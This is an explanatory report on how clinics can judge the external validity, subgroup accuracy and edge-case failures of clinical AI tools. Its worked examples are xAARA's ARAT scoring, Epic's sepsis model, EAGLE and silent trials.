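External validation means testing a tool on patients from places or periods not used to build it. xAARA has not been tested this way. Ahmed and Rikakis retrospectively analysed recordings of single sessions in one clinical context, and call for a study at several sites.

A second site might position xAARA's three synchronised cameras differently, including the one zoomed in 2.5 times on the hand. Its therapists might also use a different threshold between scores of 2 and 3. If they give a 3 to a lift that is quick but done while leaning, their scores will differ from those of software trained by therapists who give it a 2, even if the software measures the lean perfectly.

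Four outside clinicians reviewed xAARA's scores, but this does not make the validation external, because Ahmed and Rikakis do not describe any new patients for them to assess.

The 94.2% is uncertain even for patients like those in the study, and the team gives no confidence interval for it. If the 788 scores were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 93% to 96%. But the scores for one patient's exercises are likely to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, where each patient's scores are all right or all wrong, the study has 88 independent results and the interval widens to about 89% to 99%. The true width is somewhere in between.

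### Results by severity

A tool with good average accuracy can still work badly for one group of patients. Ahmed and Rikakis do not report accuracy by stroke severity. The nearest substitute is the outside clinicians' acceptance rates: 100% for 0s and 1s, 98.8% for 2s and 67.0% for 3s.

Readers can use these rates to estimate how the share of scores clinicians accept would change with the mix of patients. On a hypothetical ward where xAARA gives a 0 or 1 to 40% of movements, a 2 to 45% and a 3 to 15%, clinicians would accept 95% of its scores. In a hypothetical outpatient clinic where the same software gives a 0 or 1 to 5% of movements, a 2 to 35% and a 3 to 60%, they would accept only 80%.

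The estimate assumes that clinicians would accept the same share of the software's 3s everywhere. That share may vary, because more of the 3s will be right where more patients move normally. An outpatient clinic cannot tell from the published figures which effect would be larger, so it needs results from patients like its own.

### What the reviewers had seen

The team used the therapists' reference scores to build xAARA, so it cannot have swayed the therapists. But the four outside clinicians could see xAARA's scores while they judged. They had an hour's orientation and then spent about two and a half minutes on each task.

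The clinicians' near-perfect acceptance of 0s, 1s and 2s is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may have accepted some scores out of deference to the AI. The rejected 3s are stronger evidence, since any deference would have made the clinicians less likely to reject them.

The clinicians also differed widely, accepting 81.8%, 66.7%, 46.7% and 72.7% of the 3s. Ahmed and Rikakis do not say how many 3s each person reviewed, but these percentages fit small counts such as 9 out of 11 and 7 out of 15. If the lowest figure comes from 7 out of 15, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 73%. The study therefore gives good reason to suspect that xAARA awards too many 3s, but only a rough idea of how many.

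An overall approval rate would have hidden the problem. A clinician who reviewed 100 scores and rejected only four of the twelve 3s would have agreed with the software 96% of the time, despite rejecting a third of the 3s.

Clinicians should also check that a reported review took place. In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Ahmed and Rikakis write that they conducted a study in which five clinicians reviewed 500 ratings, but in the conclusion they call the same study ongoing and look forward to its feedback.

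### Why the kappa of 0.934 needs checking

Ahmed and Rikakis report a Cohen's kappa of 0.934 alongside the 94.2%. This is probably a different statistic from the therapists' own kappa of 0.748, so the two may not be comparable.

Ordinary, unweighted kappa is highest when chance agreement is lowest. On a four-grade scale, that happens when the software and the clinicians each use all four grades equally often. Chance agreement is then 4 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 25%, which gives the highest kappa that 94.2% agreement allows:

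highest kappa = (0.942 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.92

If some grades are more common than others, chance agreement rises and kappa falls. Kappa could be noticeably higher only if the software and the clinicians used the grades in very different proportions, which is impossible given that they agreed on 94.2% of tasks. An unweighted kappa of 0.934 would require chance agreement of about 12%.

The most likely explanation is that 0.934 is a weighted kappa, which is usually higher than an unweighted one. But the team writes that it marks weighted kappas, and it did not mark this one. The figure could also be a calculation error.

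It is fairer to compare xAARA and the therapists on the same statistic. The therapists' figures imply chance agreement of about 46%. If chance agreement were the same in xAARA's test, its unweighted kappa would be (0.942 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.89. That is still well above the therapists' 0.748, although part of the gap may come from leaving out the disputed tasks.

The same check casts doubt on the team's finding that kappa rose from 0.615 to 0.847 with richer annotations. Accuracy with the richer annotations was 87.4%, and unweighted kappa cannot exceed 0.83 at that accuracy. If the first kappa is unweighted and chance agreement stayed the same, the second should be about 0.77. The gain in accuracy still holds, but the gain in kappa is probably smaller than reported.

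### What 94.2% means for one patient's total

An accuracy of 94.2% means that 5.8% of scores are wrong, or an average of 1.1 of each patient's 19 ARAT task scores. If each wrong score is off by one point and is as likely to be too high as too low, the errors partly cancel and the total is typically off by about one point, which would change few treatment decisions.

The result is very different for a patient near the top of the scale. Suppose xAARA scores a patient 3 on all 19 tasks, for a total of 57, and clinicians dispute those 3s as often as the outside reviewers did.

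expected error = 19 × 0.33 = 6.3 points

These errors cannot cancel out, because 3 is the highest grade and a disputed 3 can only be too high. The clinicians' total would be about 51, which is lower than the AI's by more than the 5.7 points that researchers often treat as an important change.

| | Errors in both directions | Errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Average for the whole study | Near the top of the scale |
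| Share of scores wrong | 5.8% of all scores | 33% of 3s |
| Wrong scores in 19 tasks | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Typical error in the total | About 1 point, up or down | About 6 points, always too high |

Six points is the average error for patients with straight 3s, and the errors may not be spread evenly among them. A patient who leans forward on one reach will probably lean on others. If the software overlooks leaning, some of these patients will have correct totals while others will have totals that are far more than six points too high.

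The 33% is uncertain for the reasons already given, and the outside clinicians may have applied a stricter standard than the therapists who trained the system. A clinic can run its own small test by having two therapists score recordings that the software scored 3, without showing them the software's scores. If they give mostly 3s, the problem is smaller than the published review suggests. If they give many 2s, the clinic should not use the software's totals for its least impaired patients.

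### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known clinical model to fail external validation was designed to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It calculated each hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

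Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The practical results were worse than one would expect from that number. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts on 6,971 patients, of whom 843 had sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. Only 183 of the patients it identified had not already received timely antibiotics.

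Much of the gap came from the reference standard. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also counted sepsis as beginning when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team instead used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted.

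Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh described the difference as one of definitions and did not accuse the company of a faulty analysis. This is why to ask who set the reference standard before looking at the accuracy. Both figures can be correct, but only one shows whether a nurse will learn anything new from an alert.

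Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first version and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. The review also covered Epic's other models, whose results were not always this far below the developer's figures. For a score that predicts patient deterioration, the hospitals' pooled AUC was 0.79 and Epic's was 0.80.

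In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it without local tuning at three Boston-area hospitals.

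| Study | Version | Epic's AUC | AUC in the hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Patel and colleagues | 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 pooled (0.54 to 0.72 at single sites) |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2, tuned | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, tuned | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not tuned | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.86 |

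The second version did better than the first at every site when the 2026 team ran both on the same patients. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A hospital still has to check which version it has. Wong and colleagues report that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

Despite its higher AUC, the second version still produced many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a threshold that works in one hospital may be badly wrong in another.

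The model's performance also varied with severity. With the definition of sepsis that Epic used to train the second version, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.95 among emergency patients whom triage nurses had rated less urgent. Only 30 of these 25,534 patients had sepsis. Among the 1,245 who needed immediate attention, 227 had sepsis and the AUC was 0.74. A reader who saw only the overall AUC of 0.89 would not know that the model was weakest in the group where sepsis was most common.

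AI scores can also still predict what clinicians already suspect. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered a lactate test, a common early step when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

Their study was a silent trial, in which the model ran on real patients but clinicians did not see its output. At the four health systems in the other 2026 study, clinicians did see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, so the alert itself can make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They think the effect was limited, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched versions.

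Tuttle and colleagues found that the result also depends on whether researchers measure accuracy per patient or per hour. Their AUC of 0.86 is per patient. It uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. When the team instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.62 and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. The hourly analysis is closer to nurses' experience because they receive alerts hour by hour. Readers of ARAT studies should watch for a similar difference between accuracy per task and accuracy per total.

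### What authors have to disclose

Many of these questions are hard to answer because researchers leave out the details. Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a published study should contain. Many journals ask authors to follow them, though the law doesn't require it. Clinicians can use them to see what a study is missing.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 main items for studies that develop or test a prediction model, such as Epic's. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of how well an AI tool identifies a condition a patient already has. A study of ARAT scoring is closer to the second type because the software judges a movement that has already happened. The STARD-AI entries below come from *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting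 of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

| Question | TRIPOD+AI asks for | STARD-AI asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients? | Eligibility criteria, and the number and location of centres | Eligibility criteria, and whether the data reflect the patients the tool is meant for |
| Who set the standard? | Qualifications of the assessors, if the outcome needs judgement | Who annotated the data, with their background and experience |
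| Were patients kept apart? | How the researchers divided the data between development and testing | How they trained, validated and tested the tool, with sample sizes |
| Was it external? | Differences between the development and test data | How any external dataset differs from the original ones |
| Results by severity? | Accuracy for key subgroups, with confidence intervals | The range of severity among patients with the condition |
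| What had assessors seen? | Any steps to blind the assessors | Whether they had access to the tool's results |

STARD-AI also calls for authors to explain how they handled indeterminate results. For xAARA, they would need to state whether the 94.2% includes the uncertain cases that the system passes to a clinician. Another item is a cross-tabulation, a table that compares the tool's results with the reference standard. For a tool that scores from 0 to 3, the table would show how many of the 3s should have been 2s and how many of the 2s should have been 3s. This is the quickest way to find out whether the tool tends to score too high or too low, and a clinic can ask the supplier for the table if the published study lacks one.

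A complete report can still describe a poor study. Collins and colleagues say their checklist does not measure quality, and they refer readers to PROBAST, a separate tool for judging the risk of bias. Complete reports are also uncommon. *AI in Healthcare*, a review of the guidelines for medical AI, cites findings that only a fraction of published studies follow them fully.

A third guideline, DECIDE-AI, covers the stage after these accuracy studies, when clinicians first use a decision support tool with real patients. It includes safety and human factors, meaning how people work with the tool. Authors should describe who the users were, how they learned to use the tool, how often they departed from its advice, and what errors or harm occurred. xAARA's four reviewers said they would be willing to adopt the system, but they were judging recordings, and no patient's treatment depended on their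 decisions.

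## Testing edge cases before the tool is used

An edge case is one near or beyond the limits of what a tool handles well. Some are atypical because the patient, recording or condition is unlike those the developers used to build and test the tool. Others are ordinary patients whose movement falls on the border between two grades. Validation studies seldom report results for either group separately, so a clinic has to check for failures in both groups itself before it relies on the scores.

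### What causes edge cases

Some kinds of patients are missing from the training data. Software that scores movement from video often starts by locating the joints, which it learned to do mostly from pictures of able-bodied people. In *Diffusion models enable zero-shot pose estimation for lower-limb prosthetic users*, Zhou, Iskandar and Chiam (2025) ran OpenPose, a widely used program for locating joints, on videos of two people walking with a prosthetic leg. It often misplaced or missed the joints of that leg. The team then used an image generator to redraw each frame with a natural-looking leg in the same position. Errors on the prosthetic side fell by 76% for the person with an above-knee prosthesis and by 37% for the other. The movement was the same, so much of the error came from how the leg looked. A wrist splint might cause similar errors in ARAT software.

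A model can also do poorly on a group that was in its training data if the group was too small or too varied. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes EAGLE, a model that examines microscope slides of lung tumours and predicts whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. Its AUC was 0.90 on samples from the original tumour but 0.75 on samples from places the cancer had spread to. The team thinks EAGLE needs more varied examples of the second kind.

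Poor or incomplete recordings also cause errors. When OpenPose's confidence in a joint's position was below 50%, Zhou and colleagues dropped the frame and filled the gap with a smooth curve. This is common practice, but if a wooden block hides the patient's fingers for half a second, the curve could replace a fumble. In pathology, one EAGLE error came from a sample that was mostly blood, with almost no tumour. The model scored it 0.43 out of 1, although the tumour had the mutation.

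Some patients have a rare condition or several conditions at once. A stroke survivor who also has Parkinson's disease may lift a block slowly because of either condition, and software trained only on stroke has no examples of the combination. Similarly, EAGLE wrongly classified some tumours as having an EGFR mutation when they had a rarer change in another gene, such as ERBB2. The team suggests that the two kinds of tumour look alike under the microscope.

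Scores on the border between two grades are hard to get right even when the patient and the recording are ordinary. On the ARAT, the difficult border is between 2 and 3, and outside clinicians rejected a third of xAARA's 3s. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in cancer care in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*. Their system reads clinical notes and grades the side effects of immunotherapy from 0 to 5, and most of its grading errors involved grades 2 and 3.

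Finally, experts disagree about some cases. Clinicians can sometimes settle a border score with a measurement, such as timing whether a lift took more than five seconds, but a stopwatch won't help them choose between a 2 and a 3 for a quick lift done while leaning. *On Agreeing with AI*, an essay on evaluating AI by its agreement with people, describes a similar problem in intensive care. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital labelled the same 60 patients on a five-point severity scale, and their kappa was only 0.383. The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's labels, so a hospital using one of those models would be getting one consultant's opinion. On outside patients the models agreed even less, with an average kappa of 0.255.

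### Why average accuracy hides them

In this invented example, a tool is 94% accurate overall but only 60% accurate in a group that makes up 5% of patients.

| | Patients | Right scores | Wrong scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 910 | 40 | 95.8% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 940 | 60 | 94% |

A third of the tool's errors are in the small group. Even if it scored every patient in that group wrongly, its overall accuracy would still be 91%.

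A trial run on ordinary patients is unlikely to reveal the problem. Among 100 consecutive patients, about five would belong to the group, and the tool would get about two of them wrong. It would also get four other patients wrong, so nobody would have much reason to connect the two errors within the group.

### What subgroup studies have found

*Evaluating Equity in AI-Supported Functional Assessment* (2026) looked for such differences in stroke rehabilitation. Ninety adults who had had a stroke at least six months earlier reached for objects, stood up from a chair and walked, wearing motion sensors while a depth camera filmed them. Ninety-six physical and occupational therapists rated the performances by eye. The researchers converted the AI's measurements to the therapists' scale and subtracted the therapist's rating from the AI's.

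*On Agreeing with AI* reports that agreement between the AI and therapists in the study (ICC) ranged from 0.68 for leg symmetry to 0.79 for speed. The AI rated patients 1.8 to 2.9 points higher on average, far less than the study's minimal detectable change of 11 to 14 points. The gap was larger for older patients and for those whose stroke was longer ago.

The study cannot show whether the AI overrated the older patients or the therapists underrated them, because it had no third measure. According to the essay, the statistics also have a serious problem, because the analysis appears to treat the 90 patients and 96 therapists as 186 cases of one kind, although therapists have no time since stroke and patients have no years of clinical experience. The results for severity are hard to use because the paper is inconsistent about whether a high score means better or worse movement. The study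 did not compare patients by income or ethnicity. A clinic could reasonably add older patients and patients whose strokes happened long ago to its list of cases to test, but it should not use the study to estimate how much worse a tool will do on them.

The evidence about EAGLE is firmer because genetic sequencing can show whether its predictions are right. Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, tested it on 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. Its AUC was 0.83 overall, but 0.68 in Asian patients and 0.66 in 100 samples from the pleura, the lining around the lungs. There were only about 95 Asian patients, so the 95% confidence interval for their result is wide (0.55 to 0.78), but even its upper end is below the overall AUC.

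EGFR mutations were much more common in the Asian patients, so the team repeated the comparison with samples in which the mutation was equally common in both groups. The AUC was 0.67 for Asian patients and 0.83 for European patients. The intervals overlapped, but the gap was no smaller than in the first comparison.

Rakaee and colleagues also tested DeepGEM, a rival model trained on patients in China. Its AUC in the Boston hospital's Asian patients was 0.52, hardly better than chance. A supplier's assurance that the training data included a group therefore can't replace testing the model on that group.

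### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a clinic tries a tool on 30 patients with splints and it gets every score right. If the tool's true error rate is p, the chance of n right scores in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time comes from this equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If the tool makes no errors in 30 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 10%, or as high as 1% if it makes none in 300. The clinic can use the same formula to decide how many cases to test. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that affects 5% of cases, it needs about 3 / 0.05 = 60 cases.

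A clinic that already expects errors needs a different calculation, because it wants to know how common they are. If it expects clinicians to agree with about 67% of the tool's 3s and wants to measure this to within 10 percentage points, it needs:

n = 1.96² × 0.67 × 0.33 / 0.10² = 85 cases

All 85 must be cases that the tool scored 3. With 12 of them, the margin would be about 27 points either way.

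Both formulas assume that the cases are independent, which several lifts by one patient are not. Unger and colleagues tested their motion capture on 1,174 ARAT tasks and found it accurate across levels of impairment, but the tasks came from 20 patients with various neurological conditions. Even if the method worked for all 20, it could still fail for up to about 14% of patients like them. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect:

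design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of cases per patient, and r is how strongly one patient's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If each patient contributes five lifts and r is 0.5, the design effect is 3. The clinic then needs 255 lifts from 51 patients instead of 85 lifts from 85 patients.

If a group makes up 5% of patients, a clinic would have to see 1,700 patients to get 85 from that group, so the clinic has to collect edge cases on purpose.

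### Preparing a local test

The test starts with a list of expected failures, which the clinicians write before they see any of the tool's scores. Therapists can name the patients they find hard to score themselves, and whoever films the sessions will know what goes wrong with the cameras. The exclusion criteria of published studies, such as joint contractures or severe arthritis, are another good source. For an ARAT tool, the list might look like this:

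| Cause | Cases to collect |
|---|---|
| Absent from the training data | Patients with a splint, a missing finger or a wheelchair |
| Poor or incomplete recording | Loose sleeves, dim light, a camera out of position, a hand hidden by the object |
| Rare or multiple conditions | Stroke with Parkinson's disease, an arthritic shoulder or a tremor |
| Border score | Lifts that take about five seconds, or in which the trunk moves slightly |
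| Expert disagreement | Old recordings that two therapists scored differently |

Next, before testing, the clinic should decide what result would stop it from using the tool, because errors are easy to explain away once people have put work into a tool and want it to succeed. Suppose the staff will accept a 10% error rate in a group and have 30 independent cases from it. They might agree not to use the tool for that group if it makes seven or more errors.

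| True error rate in the group | Chance of seven or more errors in 30 cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 39% |
| 30% | 84% |
| 40% | 98% |

This rule would almost always reject a tool that is only 60% accurate in the group, and would seldom reject one that meets the clinic's limit. But it would pass a tool with twice the acceptable error rate more than half the time. A clinic that cannot accept this needs to test more cases or allow fewer errors. It can also name single errors serious enough to stop the test, such as a score of 3 for a patient who never lifted the block.

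Two clinicians then score every recording independently, without seeing the tool's scores. If they disagree, a small panel can review the recording. The clinic should choose the panel beforehand, since more experts do not always give a better standard. In the Glasgow study, a majority vote of all eleven consultants' models reached a kappa of only 0.254 on outside patients, compared with 0.438 when the vote was limited to consultants whose labels a model could reproduce well.

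If the panel cannot agree either, the case stays in the test as an example of expert disagreement. Dropping it would make the test overstate how well the tool will work in use.

Tools such as xAARA defer uncertain cases to a clinician, and the clinic should count these deferrals separately from right and wrong scores. A tool that defers 25 of 30 patients with splints and scores the other five correctly has done no harm, but it is of little use for that group. The clinic should also judge the tool by its results for each group, not by its overall accuracy on the collected cases, because overall accuracy depends on how many hard cases the staff chose to include.

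### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial of ARAT software, therapists would score new patients as usual while the software's scores went into a file that only the person running the trial could open. This would test the whole process, including cameras and file transfers, on the current mix of patients without affecting anyone's care.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model they built that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which children will need surgery for an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 on data held back from training, but 0.50 when the team ran it silently at a Toronto children's hospital from August to December 2020. In that trial, the model marked all 523 kidney images as obstructed, although 387 were not.

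The team first suspected a change in the patients, because the new ones were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for age and side made almost no difference. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 images, which gave an AUC of 0.91.

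Kwong and colleagues also checked the second trial by subgroup. They report that the model caught 100% of the obstructed kidneys in girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, but there were only six such images. By the equation for a run without errors, the model could still miss up to 39% of these cases, and more if some of the images came from the same girl. (The 3 / n shortcut is too rough for so few cases.) When a subgroup has a perfect score, the clinic should first check how many patients were in it.

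Campanella and colleagues had a smoother silent trial with EAGLE, which they ran at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York from May to August 2024. The laboratory would be able to skip a rapid genetic test when the score was very high or very low, and the team set the cut-offs beforehand using older slides. They had already seen that EAGLE did worse on cancer that had spread, so they assessed it only on samples from the original tumour. On 197 of these, the AUC was 0.890, about the same as on the older slides. The strictest cut-offs would have avoided 18% of rapid tests instead of the expected 25%, while the loosest would have avoided 43%, as expected.

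Results often fall by more than this. Gallifant and colleagues ran their side-effect system silently on 884 notes from May to July 2025, and its grades matched human review in 62% of them. It also detected side effects less reliably than in the earlier test on stored notes, which the team attributes to changes in the patients and in how clinicians wrote the notes. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have surpassed, so the 62% is a poor guide to how current tools perform. However, the same kinds of changes can affect newer models too.

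The silent trial should also record how often each kind of edge case occurs, as *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends for patients a model does not support. Combined with the failure rates from the collected cases, these counts show how many patients the tool's failures will affect. For example, if the tool fails for 40% of patients with splints, a clinic that sees five such patients a year can expect about two wrong scores a year.

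The most useful check in a silent trial is to compare the tool's outputs with what clinicians on site found to be true, but many published trials leave it out. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as the AUC, and far fewer made this comparison. The review also found no formal guidelines for running such a trial.

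A silent trial cannot show what happens when clinicians see the scores. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial cannot directly establish whether a tool saves reporting time. It may also miss practical problems, since nobody is waiting for the output. Penda, a primary care provider, found a problem of this kind when it introduced an AI tool that checks clinicians' decisions during visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that staff shadowing clinicians saw slow computer systems delaying the tool's feedback, which tests before the launch had not revealed.

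### Staged evidence and the small clinic

Each stage of testing can expose failures that the one before it could not. The file format problem in Toronto did not appear in the held-back data, and Penda's delays appeared only once clinicians were using the tool. This is the main argument for expanding a tool's role in steps. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose that a tool first only flag possible problems, then make recommendations that a person reviews, and finally take limited actions under supervision. It would move to the next level only when the evidence supports it.

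An ARAT tool might start by flagging recordings for a second look and later suggest scores for a therapist to confirm. Its role can vary by patient. For example, a clinic could let it suggest scores for most people while therapists score everyone who wears a splint without the tool. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that the first live use also be limited, with stopping criteria set in advance, so the clinic can apply the rule from its local test there too.

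One objection is that small clinics cannot gather this much evidence. A clinic that sees 200 stroke patients a year would see only about ten from a group that makes up 5% of them, so reaching 85 would take eight and a half years. It may also have nobody to run the trial. *AI equity mandates versus unequal AI capacity*, an article in Health Affairs, describes the kind of American hospital where this is likely, with chronic staff shortages and many patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. If only large hospitals can test their tools, patients at hospitals like these will be assessed with the least tested ones.

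Clinics can pool their cases. Nine clinics of that size would together see about 90 patients from the group in a year. They can also share software. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds new cases, runs the model and stores the results. Three institutions have used it for silent trials of EAGLE, but each had to connect it to its own systems, which takes technical staff.

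A pooled test also cannot show whether the tool works with a particular clinic's cameras and files. A few local cases may be enough to check this, because equipment faults often affect every patient. In its original test, the Toronto model wrongly marked 31% of unobstructed kidneys as obstructed. At that rate, the chance of it making this error in all of five children would have been about 0.3%, so a clinic that saw this in its only five such patients would have had good reason to suspect a fault.

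A clinic can also ask the supplier for results by subgroup, with the number of patients in each. Many suppliers will have little to offer. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 36 commercial AI tools for eye images and found no peer-reviewed evidence for seven. Only 38% of the studies in the review were independent of the manufacturer. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA had links to registered prospective trials. A small clinic has little power to make a supplier run new studies, but clinics that buy together have more.

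Using the tool for fewer patients is the option that needs the least data. A clinic that cannot test a tool on people with splints can score them by hand, just as the EAGLE team used only samples from the original tumour. In the invented example, leaving out the small group would remove a third of the errors and reduce the tool's use by only 5%. The clinic has to recognise these patients before the software scores them, which is easy with a splint and harder with an undiagnosed tremor. Leaving them out is also less fair if the tool is good, because the patients whom researchers studied least will be the last to benefit from it.

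## How clinicians judge a new tool, and what to tell them first

Clinicians form a view of a tool long before they have seen enough cases to measure its accuracy. They judge it by whether it agrees with them, whether it makes obvious mistakes, whether its reasons make sense, what colleagues say about it and what accuracy the supplier states. These cues are all somewhat related to reliability, but only stated accuracy measures it directly, and only if the tool was tested on patients like the clinic's own. A clinic can therefore help its staff by deciding what they learn about a tool before they see its first score.

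### Agreement with the clinician's own opinion

A therapist who scores a lift as 2 and then sees that the AI also gave it a 2 will usually feel more confident in both scores. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how AI information affects complex decisions, found this reaction among clinicians deciding whether to give a patient fluids or drugs to raise blood pressure. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* found that evaluators' trust in the AI correlated with how closely their decisions matched its recommendations (0.59 for lung cancer and 0.70 for liver cancer).

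Agreement between the clinician and the tool is good evidence that a score is right when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose every lift deserves a 2 or a 3, and the therapist is right 90% of the time and the software 85%. They are both right on 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of lifts and both wrong on 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. They agree on 78% of lifts, and about 2% of the scores they agree on are wrong.

In practice their mistakes are often related, because the software was trained on therapists' scores and the same lifts are hard for both to score. Suppose the software is also wrong on half of the lifts that the therapist gets wrong, while its overall accuracy stays at 85%. Both are then wrong on 5% of lifts and they agree on 85%, so about 6% of the agreed scores are wrong, three times as many as before.

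A mistaken first opinion makes this worse. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found in an experiment that pathology experts were more likely to adopt wrong AI advice when it was close to their own wrong first assessment. They were also more confident in the result. Agreement can also mislead therapists about the whole tool, because a therapist who overlooks trunk movement will think highly of software that overlooks it too.

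### Visible mistakes

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust in a tool fell sharply after they saw it make errors, even though it was performing within the expected range.

Clinicians are right to give a mistake more weight than a success. Suppose a therapist wants to know whether a tool is 94% or 80% accurate. An error is 3.3 times as likely if the tool is 80% accurate, but a correct score is only 1.2 times as likely if it is 94% accurate. It therefore takes seven or eight correct scores to offset about one error.

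A 94% accurate tool has a 71% chance of making at least one error in its first 20 scores, so a therapist who gives up on a tool at the first error will usually reject good ones. Lucky starts are also common, because an 80% accurate tool will get all of its first five scores right about a third of the time.

Clinicians can also react only to the mistakes they recognise. A 3 for a patient who never lifted the block is obviously wrong, but few clinicians would notice a mistaken 3 for a patient who leaned slightly, even though xAARA's most common errors are between 2 and 3.

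### Plausible reasons

Some tools give reasons for their output. Clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics tested one in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026). Their trust dropped at once when a reason was illogical, such as when the tool attributed a risk to a value of zero. When the tool's output differed from their own judgment, they learned from it only if the reasons were clinically plausible.

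A sensible reason for an AI tool's answer is less reassuring than it seems, though an absurd one is a useful warning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. In the experiment, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that newer ones have overtaken. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

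CORA's sources were a useful guide to whether its answers were right. On 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians thought at least one source supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But these percentages imply that 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers had a source that most of the physicians thought supported them.

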